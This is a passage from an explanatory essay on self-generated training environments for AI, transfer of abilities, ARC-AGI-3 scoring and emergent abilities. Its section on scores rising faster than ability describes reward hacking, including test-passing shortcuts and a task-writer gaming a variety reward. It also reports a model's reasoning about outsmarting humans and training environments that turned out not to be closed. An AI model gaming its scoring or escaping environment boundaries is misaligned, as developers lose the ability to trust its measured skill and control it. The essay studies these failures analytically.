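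Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist who was not involved, told Quanta Magazine that he saw "no groundbreaking methods" in the work, and asked whether the result was surprising after similar successes in video games. He was right that the learning methods were standard. But the researchers had put every object in the arena themselves, so it is striking that they didn't know everything players could do with them.

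The other team kept making the task harder, but the objects and the physics limited the variety of strategies. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the number of possible strategies is bounded and that players probably won't get past six without changes to the environment. When they randomised the arena less, fewer strategies appeared. Progress also depended on the size of the training batches. The standard set-up used batches of 64,000 pieces of experience, and players trained with batches of 16,000 or 8,000 never reached the fourth strategy.

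Competition also makes scores hard to interpret, because neither team's score changes if both improve equally. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to stop box surfing, probably because small teams often didn't have time to lock every box. The researchers therefore tracked progress by measuring how far the players moved the boxes and ramps and how many they locked.

A better opponent doesn't guarantee lasting progress either. In rock-paper-scissors, a player can learn to beat rock with paper, then paper with scissors, then scissors with rock, and end up back where it started. Developers can reduce this cycling by training against a mixture of opponents, according to *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026).

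An environment full of other learners doesn't need a score. *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) describes an experiment at Harvard's Kempner Institute in which simple agents had to find food and water. Those that found more left more offspring, with random mutations. When food and water were far apart, agents with good senses reliably evolved the ability to make long journeys between them. In small worlds, useful behaviours sometimes appeared and then vanished because of bad luck early on. Larger worlds supported larger populations, which were more likely to survive such accidents. The experiment suggests that the size of an environment affects how reliably an ability develops, though the researchers don't present their method as a practical way to build AI systems.

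### Unsupervised environment design

A program can also design the tasks if it can tell which ones are worth practising. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) studied this problem with mazes in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. People specified what a maze could contain, and a program chose where to put the walls, the starting point and the exit.

Two simple ways to design mazes work badly. Placing walls at random mostly produces scattered blocks that are easy to walk around. Rewarding the designer whenever the learner fails encourages the designer to wall off the exit, and the learner gains nothing from a maze it can't solve.

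The researchers instead rewarded the designer for the learner's regret, which is the difference between the best reward anyone could have got and the reward the learner did get. Since nobody knows the best possible reward in advance, they trained a second learner to estimate it:

regret = second learner's reward − main learner's reward

Suppose solving a maze quickly earns close to 1 and failing earns 0. The two learners might get these average rewards:

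| Maze | Main learner | Second learner | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| One wall with a gap | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Long winding corridor | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Exit walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The designer gets no reward for the open room, which is too easy, or for the walled-off exit, which is impossible. It gets the most for the wall with a gap. After some practice, the main learner also scores 0.8 on that maze, so the regret there falls to zero and the corridor becomes the designer's best choice. The tasks get harder as the learner improves, without anyone setting a schedule. Because faster solutions score higher, the reward also favors the easiest maze that the main learner fails and the second learner solves.

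After training, the researchers tested the learners on two difficult human-designed mazes. Learners trained with regret solved one in 40% of trials and the other in 18%. Learners trained against a designer whose only goal was to make them fail solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and those trained on random mazes solved neither. Regret clearly did best, though the exact percentages are uncertain because each method had only 50 trials per maze.

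The method has two ceilings. First, if both learners fail a solvable maze, the estimated regret is zero, so the designer has no incentive to build that maze even though it might be useful practice. Second, people still decide what the designer can build. A grid of limited size has a hardest maze, so the method makes better use of a fixed space of tasks but doesn't enlarge it.

### Absolute Zero

A language model can write tasks as computer programs, which gives it a much larger range of tasks to work with. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a single model both to set programming exercises and to solve them. The model writes a short program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to get the output. For example, the program might double a number and add 3, so an input of 5 gives 13. This provides three kinds of exercise: work out the output from the program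 and the input, find an input that makes the program produce 13, or write the program from several examples of inputs and outputs. The interpreter then checks the answer.

To judge an exercise, the system has the model try to solve it several times. The model gets no reward for setting an exercise that it always solves or never solves. Otherwise, the reward is 1 minus the share of attempts that succeed. This seems to favour exercises that the model hardly ever solves, but those usually fail every trial attempt and so earn nothing. If the model has a probability p of solving an exercise and makes eight attempts, the expected reward for setting it is:

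(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

With eight attempts, this value is 0.07 for an exercise that the model has a 1% chance of solving and 0.50 for one that it has a 50% chance of solving. It peaks at 0.65 when the chance is about 26%, so the rule favours exercises near that level of difficulty.

The researchers tested the trained models on standard mathematics and coding problems written by people. A code-specialised version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters improved from an average of 23.9 to 39.1 in mathematics and from 56.6 to 61.6 in coding. Its combined score was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on problems that people had collected. Larger models gained more. The combined score rose by 5.7 points for the model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for 7 billion and 13.2 for 14 billion. On tests similar to the practice exercises, the smallest model levelled off after about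 200 training steps, while the larger two kept improving.

"Absolute zero" refers only to the practice exercises. The models had already been pretrained on human text and code, and the researchers chose the programming language, the three kinds of exercise and the reward rules. The variety of exercises mattered. In a separate test with a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model, the final score fell from 46.8 to 43.3 when the model practised only predicting outputs.

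Training the model to set better exercises mattered less. When Zhao and colleagues trained the general-purpose model only on solving exercises, it still scored 45.4, up from 39.8 before training, which is 5.6 of the full method's 7.0-point gain. However, this test didn't hold exercise-setting fixed. Both roles use the same parameters, so training the model to solve exercises also changes the ones it sets.

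A model can stop improving even with an unlimited supply of exercises. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that Absolute Zero's exercises got harder during training while the model's answers became less varied. If the solver gives the same answer to a task every time, neither it nor the task-setter learns anything. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) found this in a similar system. Under one learning algorithm, the solver became almost deterministic, nearly every task had a success rate of 0% or 100%, and the task-setter had no signal left to learn from. Under another, the variety in the solver's answers remained stable. Whether an environment keeps producing improvement can therefore depend on the learning algorithm.

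### R-Zero and learning without a verifier

R-Zero trains two copies of the same base model, one to write problems and one to solve them. It has no outside verifier, so it relies on how consistently the solver's answers agree. This lets the solver practise on problems that no program can check, but its answers can agree and still be wrong.

Suppose a solver answers a problem nine times, and training treats the most common answer as correct. Suppose also that its wrong answers are all the same, which is the worst case. If the solver has a 60% chance of being right on each attempt, the majority will be right about 73% of the time, so training usually pushes it in the right direction. At 40%, the majority will be right only about 27% of the time, and training will usually reinforce the error. The model therefore improves on problems it was already fairly good at and gets worse on those where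 it has a consistent misconception. If wrong answers are scattered, the correct one can win with less than half of the votes, so the method can work better than this example suggests.

R-Zero's solver improves at first and then levels off. In experiments with models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* found that the problem-writer stagnated around the same time. Standard measures of variety, which are based on the wording of the problems, did not detect this. *R-Diverse* (2026) offers an explanation. A problem about two trains and a problem about two taps filling a bath can use different words but require the same reasoning. Checking for variety only within each batch also lets the problem-writer return to old problems in later batches.

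One remedy is to bring in material from outside the model. *Dr. Zero* (2026) describes a system that writes its own practice questions for web search, without human-written examples, but takes its information from an external search environment.

### SPADE

*SPADE*, published by Liu, Yu and colleagues in August 2026, combines several of these ideas. A single language model writes whole environments as Python programs and then practises in them. Each program contains the starting situation, the effects of every possible action and the rules for scoring. An environment might be a game of several turns, or a set of simulated software tools with a database that the model has to update. The model writes environments after reading documents from a large collection of human text and code, and it can also build on its own earlier environments that proved useful.

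SPADE measures regret without a second learner. The model writes a hint for each environment, then plays the environment with and without the hint. In one task about audio settings, the average reward was 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it, so the regret was 0.35. An environment that is too easy or impossible scores close to zero, because the hint makes no difference.

Regret makes up only 40% of the reward for designing an environment. The other 60% depends on whether the model wins between 40% and 60% of the time. The two smaller models often played no better with the hint than without it, yet both still improved. The win-rate part of the reward may account for most of their improvement.

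The largest model, with 30 billion parameters, improved from 50.2 to 58.3 on average across eight tests of mathematics, science, coding and reasoning. The researchers also trained it on fixed environments and with parts of SPADE removed:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 50.2 |
| Fixed environments written in advance by the same model | 51.4 |
| Fixed set of hand-built environments with adjustable difficulty | 53.0 |
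| Fixed environments written in advance by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| SPADE without the memory of earlier environments | 53.2 |
| SPADE without the documents | 53.5 |
| SPADE without designer training or memory | 40.5 |
| Full SPADE | 58.3 |

The comparison with GPT-5.5 is the most informative, because the environments written by this stronger model didn't adapt to the learner and produced a much smaller gain. Those environments were also written without the memory, so the lack of adaptation may not explain the whole difference. Most of SPADE's gain came from procedurally generated reasoning puzzles, which are closest to the games it practised on. Three of the four puzzle categories improved by 14 to 18 points, while the two sets of competition mathematics problems improved by about 1 point each.

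The weaker versions also show how self-made environments fail. Without the documents, the model at one point wrote the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row. Practice made the model worse when the researchers removed both designer training and memory. The effect was much larger than in Absolute Zero, although here two components were removed at once. Writing a complete environment is also harder than writing a short program, so an untrained designer has more ways to get it wrong.

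Full SPADE held up through all 400 training steps, but that is too short a run to show that it has no ceiling. Even late in training, the model won between 20% and 80% of the time in only about a third of its environments, so most of them were still too easy or too hard to be very useful. Liu and colleagues also accept that the model can't write environments more complex than it can express. That ceiling can rise as the model improves, but nobody has shown that it keeps rising.

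### When scores rise faster than ability

All of these methods train a model to do whatever scores well. If the scoring has a flaw, the model can learn to exploit it, which researchers call reward hacking. The score then rises faster than the ability it is supposed to measure.

Suppose a verifier runs a few tests on a model's code, and 4% of the model's attempts pass by shortcuts that don't properly solve the problem. On an easy problem, another 40% of attempts are real solutions. On a hard problem, only 1% are. Suppose also that training continues until every attempt passes, and that the ratio of real solutions to shortcuts stays the same. On the easy problem, 91% of attempts end up as real solutions. On the hard one, the pass rate rises from 5% to 100%, but the share of real solutions rises from 1% to 20%, so only 19 of the 95 percentage points gained are real improvement. The same flaw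 inflates the measured gain far more on hard problems, which are the ones developers care about most when judging whether a model has reached a new level.

Developers can close some of these gaps. When Absolute Zero has its model write a program from examples, it gives the model only half of them and uses the rest to check the program. Otherwise, the model could write a program that just lists the right answers. But each fix covers only the shortcuts that someone has thought of. In hide-and-seek, some hiders escaped by leaving the arena behind a shield of boxes. Liu and colleagues cite work in which researchers rewarded a task-writing model for variety, and it earned the reward without writing more varied tasks.

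Self-made environments are especially vulnerable to flawed scoring because the same model writes the task and the scoring rules. SPADE checks that each program runs, and for tool-use tasks it also uses a language model to check that success is possible. These checks remove many broken tasks, but a program can pass them and still reward the wrong thing.

A verifier also gives no information about the parts of a model's behaviour that it doesn't check. Zhao and colleagues noticed that one of their models, based on Llama 3.1, occasionally wrote worrying passages in its reasoning, including one about outsmarting "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The interpreter could not detect these passages because it checked only the final answers.

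Designers can be wrong about an environment's boundaries as well as its scoring. In 2026, some training environments that developers had meant to be closed turned out not to be.

### The case for open-ended environments

An environment is open-ended if it keeps producing tasks that are new to the learner and that the learner can still learn from. Some researchers think such environments are the route to general intelligence. The computer scientist Jeff Clune argued for a version of this idea in 2019 under the name "AI-generating algorithms". As Liu and colleagues summarise his argument, open-ended self-improvement requires a vast space of possible tasks. They think code can provide this space, because a program can represent any environment that a computer can simulate.

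Hughes and colleagues argued in 2024 that open-endedness is essential for superhuman AI. One reason to agree is that a system that has overtaken people may have little left to learn from tasks that people set. *Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver and Richard Sutton, similarly emphasises learning from a system's own interactions with its environment. High-quality human text is limited, but a system can keep generating new experience as long as it has computing power and something useful to practise.

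Evolution is the main precedent for open-ended growth. Baker and colleagues point out that organisms create new problems for each other whenever they adapt, much as the hiders and seekers did. Nobody designed those problems, and the process eventually produced human intelligence. But it took billions of years in an environment far richer than any simulation, so we can't infer from it how much computing power such growth would take.

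A serious objection is that many tasks have no verifier. Absolute Zero accepts only programs that give the same output every time, which excludes a lot of useful software and all work that isn't software. SPADE handles more tasks because its model writes a new verifier for each environment, but that verifier still has to be code. Neither system lets a model practise judging a legal argument or managing a team unless someone can score success reliably. Using agreement among the model's own answers as the training signal avoids the need for a verifier, but it also reinforces the model's mistakes.

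These mistakes can also build up. A model that learns from a badly scored task may then write worse tasks and learn from those. An outside check can break this cycle, which is why the interpreter is so valuable in Absolute Zero. SPADE's documents add new subject matter, but they don't check whether the scoring is right.

Cost is another limit. Liu and colleagues cite press reports that major AI companies have considered spending more than $1 billion a year on environments, and that start-ups have raised hundreds of millions of dollars to build them. Self-made environments could reduce this cost, since people would no longer have to write each one. But a realistic simulation of a hospital or laboratory needs information about how those places work, which a model can't get just by practising against itself.

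So far, the evidence indicates that self-made environments can keep a model improving for longer than a fixed set can, at least in areas where a program can check the results. The experiments don't support the claim that such environments lead to general intelligence. They used models of up to 30 billion parameters and fairly short training runs, and several of the systems stalled when their tasks became repetitive or their answers too uniform. It is also unclear what kind of ability these environments produce. Commenting on the hide-and-seek work in Quanta Magazine, the computer scientist Marc Toussaint asked whether such research aims to adapt agents to one niche or to teach them to solve problems in situations they have never experienced.

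## Whether abilities reach beyond the environment that produced them

AlphaZero surpassed the best programs at chess, shogi and Go, but DeepMind trained it separately for each game, and the copy that learned Go can't play chess. A system like this can improve extremely fast without getting any closer to general intelligence. Unless people build an environment for every kind of work, general ability can rise quickly only if practice in one environment also improves performance in others, an effect researchers call transfer.

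How quickly an AI system could learn to do all useful work depends heavily on whether its abilities reach beyond its training environments. As an invented example, suppose that work consists of 1,000 kinds of task, and a developer can build good training environments for 50 of them a year. If each environment teaches only its own kind of task, covering all 1,000 takes 20 years. If each also teaches three similar kinds, it takes 5 years. If instead a system that has mastered 200 varied kinds can do all the others without practice, it gains 50 kinds a year for four years and then the remaining 800 at once.

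Near transfer is improvement on tasks that closely resemble the practice tasks, such as when a program trained on small mazes gets better at larger ones. Far transfer is improvement on tasks that have little in common with the practice tasks, such as when practice at mathematics makes a system better at legal argument. There is no sharp line between near and far transfer.

A system can also enter a new setting with no useful skill and learn quickly. Suppose two systems each play an unfamiliar game three times. One scores 60 every time, and the other scores 10, 40 and 70. The first system brought a skill that it didn't improve, while the second brought an ability to learn. A test that allowed only one attempt would rank the first system higher, even though the second plays better by the third attempt.

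### The argument from human evolution

Human beings are the usual example of far transfer. Nate Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, predicted that AI systems will at some point make a "sharp left turn", when they start to work really well in domains far beyond their training. He argued mainly by comparison with our own species. The argument has four premises:

1. Natural selection shaped our ancestors' minds for a narrow range of problems, such as making hand axes and outwitting each other.
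2. Those minds could later do mathematics, build nuclear reactors and fly to the Moon, although selection had never favoured anyone for doing so.
3. A fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like design produced this breadth, and quickly by evolution's standards.
4. AI training resembles natural selection closely enough to come across a similar change while developers are training a system on something narrower.

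If all four are true, training on a limited set of tasks could suddenly produce a system with very general ability.

Soares expects this because he thinks many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately. He compares these lessons to arithmetic, which is the same whatever is being counted. Steven Byrnes quotes a similar explanation from Yudkowsky in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the dispute. In his account, a system with a wrong belief makes wrong predictions in any field, and training can correct these. Nothing comparable corrects a system's goals if they happen to produce good behaviour on the training tasks. Soares's main worry is therefore that a system's abilities will carry over to new domains while its developers' safety training doesn't.

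The sharp left turn doesn't require recursive self-improvement. Soares points out that humans became far more capable than other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

Yudkowsky put more weight on how small the biological change was. In a 2021 written discussion with Christiano, he noted that natural selection adds only a few genes at a time. If humans became able to work in so many domains at once, he reasoned, adding fairly little to a chimpanzee must be enough to produce that ability. He also cited chimpanzees to dispute the idea that a slightly weaker AI will always give warning by having a slightly smaller effect. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of our "brain tech" but far less than 10% of our impact on the environment.

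### Was it the brain or the culture?

Quintin Pope (2023) argued in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that people became so capable because culture allowed them to start passing on what they had learned. In his account, almost everything that other animals learn dies with them, and only their genes carry information forward.

Pope roughly estimates that culture advances around 100,000 times faster than genes. He assumes that a brain makes two learning updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, and that only one ten-thousandth of what a generation learns survives in its culture. That is equivalent to about 120,000 updates in the time natural selection makes one.

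According to Pope, AI developers have no such reserve to draw on, because they already use most of their computing power to train one large model rather than to search through millions of small ones. They usually start each new model from scratch, but each also uses far more computing power than the last. If each model used ten times as much as its predecessor, recovering all the computing power used on earlier models would increase the next model's total by only about 11%.

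Pope also denies that modern people are an example of transfer. A physicist grows up in the modern world and spends years learning from material that earlier generations prepared, so the physicist is more like a new training run on better data than a mind trained in the Stone Age and then put to work on physics. If human abilities broadened because the training material did, the human case gives no reason to expect an AI system's abilities to broaden suddenly without broader training data.

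The timing fits this view fairly well. A commenter on *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, a reply to Pope, dates the first *Homo sapiens* to around 300,000 years ago and farming to 12,000 years ago. By those dates, our species spent 96% of its history as hunter-gatherers, with tools that improved only gradually. If a change in the brain made people capable of physics, the effect took a very long time to appear.

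But somebody had to discover the physics before anyone could teach it. Byrnes points out that human mathematicians built their whole subject from scratch, without a program to check their proofs. If you lock a group of them in a building for a month with pens and paper, they come out knowing more mathematics. He thinks this kind of progress requires people to generate ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on those. Pope explains how ideas spread, but says much less about how people tell good ideas from bad ones in fields where nothing checks them. Byrnes calls this ability discernment and thinks an AI system that had it in every field could go far beyond its training data.

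Jan Kulveit, who wrote the reply to Pope, doubts that the bottleneck existed. Other animals pass information to their young by teaching, imitation and changes to their surroundings, such as beaver dams. In monkeys, about 10% of the neurons in two regions of the cortex respond both when the animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it, which Kulveit takes as a sign of a large capacity for imitation. If so, opening a channel between generations can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps humans stumbled on something small and specific to send through it, such as symbolic language, and a discovery like that could come very suddenly.

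Pope concludes that if we understand what caused the human jump, and that cause is absent from AI development, we should stop using evolution to forecast AI at all. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out nearly every argument from past cases. I put less weight on that than on Kulveit's objection, since it is reasonable to drop a comparison once you know that what caused the past result is absent from the new case.

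 Kulveit attacks the condition itself: if nobody knows the cause, nobody can say that AI training lacks it.

### Was evolution selecting for the right thing?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano accepts that the jump from chimpanzee to human abilities was abrupt but doesn't expect AI to repeat it. Richard Ngo quotes his argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Natural selection favoured chimpanzees that had more offspring, and making tools or accumulating culture had little to do with that. Because evolution had not been selecting for those abilities, a simple change could improve them hugely. AI developers are always trying to make their systems more useful, so they should find such changes early and in small steps.

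Rohin Shah defended this view in the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* with the example of a physics student who takes up abstract algebra and, after years of related mathematics, learns it much faster than a beginner would. A graph of the student's progress would show a sudden jump in algebra but steady improvement in physics. Shah argued that we should expect jumps in whatever the learner wasn't working on.

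Yudkowsky conceded that the growth of generality should look at least somewhat different when people are aiming for it, and that training on very large datasets had opened another route to broad but shallow ability. But he replied that the small change still exists, and that developers could come across it before the shallower systems have had much effect on the world.

Ngo had two other replies. One was that the usefulness of culture might rise abruptly. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, a chain of copying lasts about 10 steps on average, but at 95% it lasts about 20. A small improvement in memory or attention could make culture much more valuable, even if selection had favoured culture all along.

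Ngo's other reply was that developers can miss things too. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Minsky and Papert criticised them in *Perceptrons*. Ngo gave only a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple and powerful change to their systems. Developers may also be unable to train for what they want, and have to train on what they can measure and hope the skills generalise. This describes reinforcement learning with verifiers rather well, since developers want a system that is useful at most kinds of work, but the training signal comes mostly from tasks that a program can check.

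The dispute depends mostly on whether a small change in design made human minds so broad. If it did, AI training might find something similar. If culture made them broad, language models have already received much of the benefit by training on human writing. Christiano objects mainly to the claim about speed, since developers could reach far transfer gradually. Human history proves that a mind can become competent in fields its ancestors never encountered, but it is weak evidence about whether this will happen suddenly in an AI system, because the cause of the human jump remains uncertain. Byrnes takes the sharp left turn seriously, but he also thinks evolution is a poor model of AI training and expects the change to take longer than a single training run.

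### An agent that learned new tasks quickly

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind, 2023) tested how well an agent called AdA learns in new settings. The researchers trained AdA on a vast range of tasks in a simulated world, then gave it 30 hand-written tasks it had never practised. AdA and a group of human players both got repeated trials at these tasks, and the researchers measured how the score on the last trial changed with the number of trials allowed.

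AdA and the human players both improved with more trials. On most tasks, AdA's score rose at least as steeply as theirs, especially over the first few trials. The agent was therefore doing more than repeating a fixed routine from training.

In one version of the comparison, the researchers divided each group's scores by that group's own maximum, to allow for systematic differences between the agent and people. After that adjustment, a player who climbs from 0 to 40 looks the same as one who climbs from 0 to 80, so the adjusted scores can't show which group performed better. The new tasks also took place in the kind of world AdA had trained in. The experiment is good evidence that practice on varied tasks can teach a system to learn quickly in a familiar world, but it didn't test whether the system could do so in an unfamiliar one.

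### From mathematics and code to other subjects

Language models practise mostly on mathematics and code, so the practical question is how far their gains spread to other subjects. The Absolute Zero experiment is encouraging for two neighbouring subjects, because practice on programming exercises alone raised the code-specialised model's mathematics score about three times as much as its coding score. But the model had started much lower in mathematics, and the exercises may have taught it to use knowledge it already had from pretraining.

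SPADE, the 2026 system that writes its own games, generalized much less. It improved a lot on puzzles that resembled those games but hardly at all on competition mathematics, which looks like near transfer.

Both projects tested subjects in which answers are easy to check, and neither shows what happens to legal argument, management or literary writing. Byrnes reports that OpenAI's early reasoning model o1 did better on new problems in science and mathematics. He had also heard that such models got slightly worse at poetry, though he said he wasn't sure of it. That remark is weak evidence, but it illustrates how practice in one subject can leave another unchanged or even harm it.

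The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of tests of general intelligence, is fairly pessimistic in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It holds that current reasoning models can automate a field when the base model already knows enough about it and the field provides exact feedback on success. On this view, developers have to bring each new field into the training environment, much as in the example with 50 environments a year. The Foundation wrote this when the best models scored below 1% on its newest test, and the scores have since changed a great deal.

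### ARC-AGI-3

The test, also called ARC-AGI-3, consists of small video games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can use a few keys or select a cell. The player has to work out what the actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols so that players would rely only on very basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and that things can be inside other things.

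The designers also tried to make sure that solving one game wouldn't reveal how to solve another. They checked whether one program could solve two games in at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. If the separate solutions had 200 lines each, for example, a joint solution of 200 lines or fewer would suggest that the games were too similar.

The Foundation had ten members of the public try each game and kept only games that at least two of them solved completely. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that every game met this standard, not that a typical person solves them all.

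The score depends on how many actions the player needs:

level score = (human actions ÷ system's actions)²

The human figure comes from a fairly efficient player among those who completed the level. If that person needed 10 actions and the system needs 20, the system gets 25% for the level. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last a third.

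When the test came out in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any leading model, 0.50%. The official test used 55 games that the Foundation keeps private. A system that completed only the first level of four of these games, as efficiently as a person, would score about 0.5%. The Foundation later reported scores of 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September.

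The squared formula exaggerates the last part of this rise. If a system completed every level with the same efficiency, a score of 30.16% would mean it needed about 1.8 times as many actions as the human player, and 62.7% about 1.3 times as many, so the score doubled while the number of actions fell by less than a third. Going from almost nothing to 30% was the bigger change, because it meant completing many levels that earlier models couldn't.

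Better handling of long histories probably explains some of the progress. A single picture has 4,096 cells, so if each cell takes one token, 250 pictures take more than a million tokens. The Foundation's original paper called handling such long histories a central challenge. Models may also have become better at exploring and planning, or their developers may have trained them on similar games. It isn't possible to distinguish these explanations from the scores alone. The testing software, or harness, may matter too, because it controls what a model sees, which tools it can use and how it keeps track of earlier steps. In March, the Foundation gave models a short prompt and no tools, while the 62.7% comes from what it calls its Standard harness.

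On the same day in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, the Provider Adapter, which uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's history. The 37-point difference is an elicitation gap, not further learning. The Foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure because the Standard harness doesn't depend on which company made the model. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with another model's score on the Standard harness would confuse differences between the models with differences between the harnesses. The higher figure still matters for judging what Astra can do, since people can use the model with good software.

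The Foundation had already seen that results obtained with a harness can mislead. A team at Duke University built a harness after studying three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but on yet another game the model scored 0.0% with or without it. Averaging the two scores would have suggested a middling general ability that the model didn't have.

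### Telling transfer from coverage

A high score on a test is evidence of far transfer only if the test was unfamiliar to the model. The Foundation believes that its two earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, lost some of their value because models had become familiar with them. Both used puzzles in which coloured grids were written as numbers. When the Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt did not include the test's name or the colour each number stood for. But the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which was the correct code, so it had evidently seen a lot of related material.

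This can happen even if the hidden puzzles never leak. A developer can have a model write similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, as in the self-made environments described earlier. After millions of such puzzles, a hidden one is likely to resemble something the model has practised. The same test then measures near transfer instead of far transfer.

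ARC-AGI-3 is harder to train for because its test games are secret and deliberately different from the public ones. But a company could still train on thousands of its own grid games, and outsiders know too little about the leading models' training to rule that out.

Another approach is to change the rules so that familiar knowledge gives the wrong answer. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), a study of people thinking aloud while they play ARC-AGI-3, found that both people and language models guess how some games work by analogy with things they already know, before trying the relevant action. The study suggests making games with counterfactual rules and cites Mars, a 2024 test that alters terrain, characters' behaviour and task dependencies. Suppose a system scores 90 on ordinary games and 20 on altered ones, while people fall only from 90 to 75. Most of the system's success on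 the ordinary games probably came from knowing how such games usually work. If its score instead falls no further than people's, it is probably learning the rules as it plays.

The most direct test, which only a developer can run, is to train two models in the same way, except that only one model's data includes grid games. If the model trained on grid games scores 60 and the other scores 55, most of the ability came from practice at other things, whereas scores of 60 and 8 would mean that the grid games supplied nearly all of it. Repeating the training of a leading model would be extremely expensive, so a developer would probably have to use smaller models, which may transfer less of what they learn than large ones do.

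## Why an ability can appear suddenly during training

The best reported score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months. People who call a rise like this sudden may mean that the score jumped, that the skill behind it jumped, or that nobody could have predicted the jump. Any one of these can be true without the others.

A score can jump while the skill improves steadily. Suppose a learner driver makes five serious mistakes in the first practice test and one fewer in each test after that, and the examiner passes only drivers who make none. The driver fails five tests and then passes the sixth. Anyone who had counted the mistakes would have seen the steady improvement and could have predicted when the driver would pass.

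A skill can also jump while the score stays the same. A child who has memorised the multiplication tables up to twelve gets full marks on a test of those tables. If she then learns long multiplication, she can suddenly multiply numbers of any length, but she still gets full marks on the test.

A sudden improvement can be predictable. A developer who is about to connect a model to a calculator knows that its arithmetic will improve abruptly. Growth can also be steady and still exceed a forecast, as in the earlier example of a time horizon that doubled every four months instead of every twelve.

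### How scoring can create a jump

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) drew attention to abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as developers built larger models. They called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". In one example, the smaller versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, got almost no arithmetic problems right, while a version with 13 billion parameters did clearly better. They concluded that nobody can predict such abilities just by extrapolating from smaller models.

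Much of the evidence came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that many research groups wrote together. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of this research, describes two measures that the BIG-Bench researchers proposed. Linearity is high when scores rise steadily with model size, and breakthroughness is high when only the largest models succeed. Both measures describe the score, so high breakthroughness doesn't show that the skill itself jumped.

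Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo objected in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that researchers had created most of the jumps by giving credit only for completely correct answers. For example, suppose an answer needs ten steps and the model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is then p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of correct steps | Chance that all ten are right |
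|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 65% | 6.5 | 1.3% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

Suppose a task has ten steps and an answer counts only if every step is correct. Raising the model's accuracy on each step from 50% to 65% adds about one percentage point to its score on complete answers. Raising it from 90% to 95% adds 25 points, though the improvement per step is only a third as large. A graph of complete answers therefore looks flat and then rises sharply, even though the model was learning the steps all along.

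A small test makes the flat part look flatter. At 50% accuracy per step, a test with 100 questions has a 91% chance of recording no correct answers, so the researchers would probably report that the ability is absent. A test with 10,000 questions would record about ten correct answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked both points on GPT-3 models. When they scored arithmetic answers by how many tokens needed changing to correct them, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they added more questions, they found that the smaller models got some answers completely right. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed for BIG-Bench tests appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match with the correct answer. The other gave full credit on a multiple-choice question if the model rated the right option most probable, and none otherwise, so an increase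 in that option's probability from 24% to 26% could raise the score from zero to full marks.

This is a strong objection to inferring a jump in skill from a jump in score. It is weaker against Wei and colleagues' claim about prediction, because a forecaster who has only small models' all-or-nothing scores still can't tell when models will start to succeed. To predict that, the forecaster needs to know which finer measure to use.

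### When only the complete answer matters

Partial credit can accurately track a model's progress but still be the wrong measure of what it can do in practice. A phone number with nine of its ten digits correct won't reach the right person. If breaking into a computer network takes ten steps and any failure ends the attempt, a model that completes eight steps on average is of little use to an attacker.

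Repeated attempts make the practical change even sharper. With 20 independent tries, an attacker whose model gets each step right half the time has a 2% chance of breaking in at least once. At 65% per step, the chance is 24%, and at 80% it is 90%. A gradual improvement in the model's skill can therefore take a network from fairly safe to very likely compromised.

When a steadily improving ability becomes useful depends on the task. An autopilot that lands safely 99% of the time is useless to an airline, and becomes useful only with the last fraction of a per cent. A model that proves one theorem in a hundred could already be very valuable if a program can check its proofs and discard the failures. The same smooth improvement can therefore become useful years earlier in one field than in another.

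Someone who knows the steps and can measure each one could forecast the change, but small errors compound. On a 10-step task, a forecaster who expects 90% success per step when the true rate is 95% will predict an overall success rate of 35% instead of 60%. On a 100-step task, expecting 99% per step when the true rate is 99.5% causes an error of about the same size.

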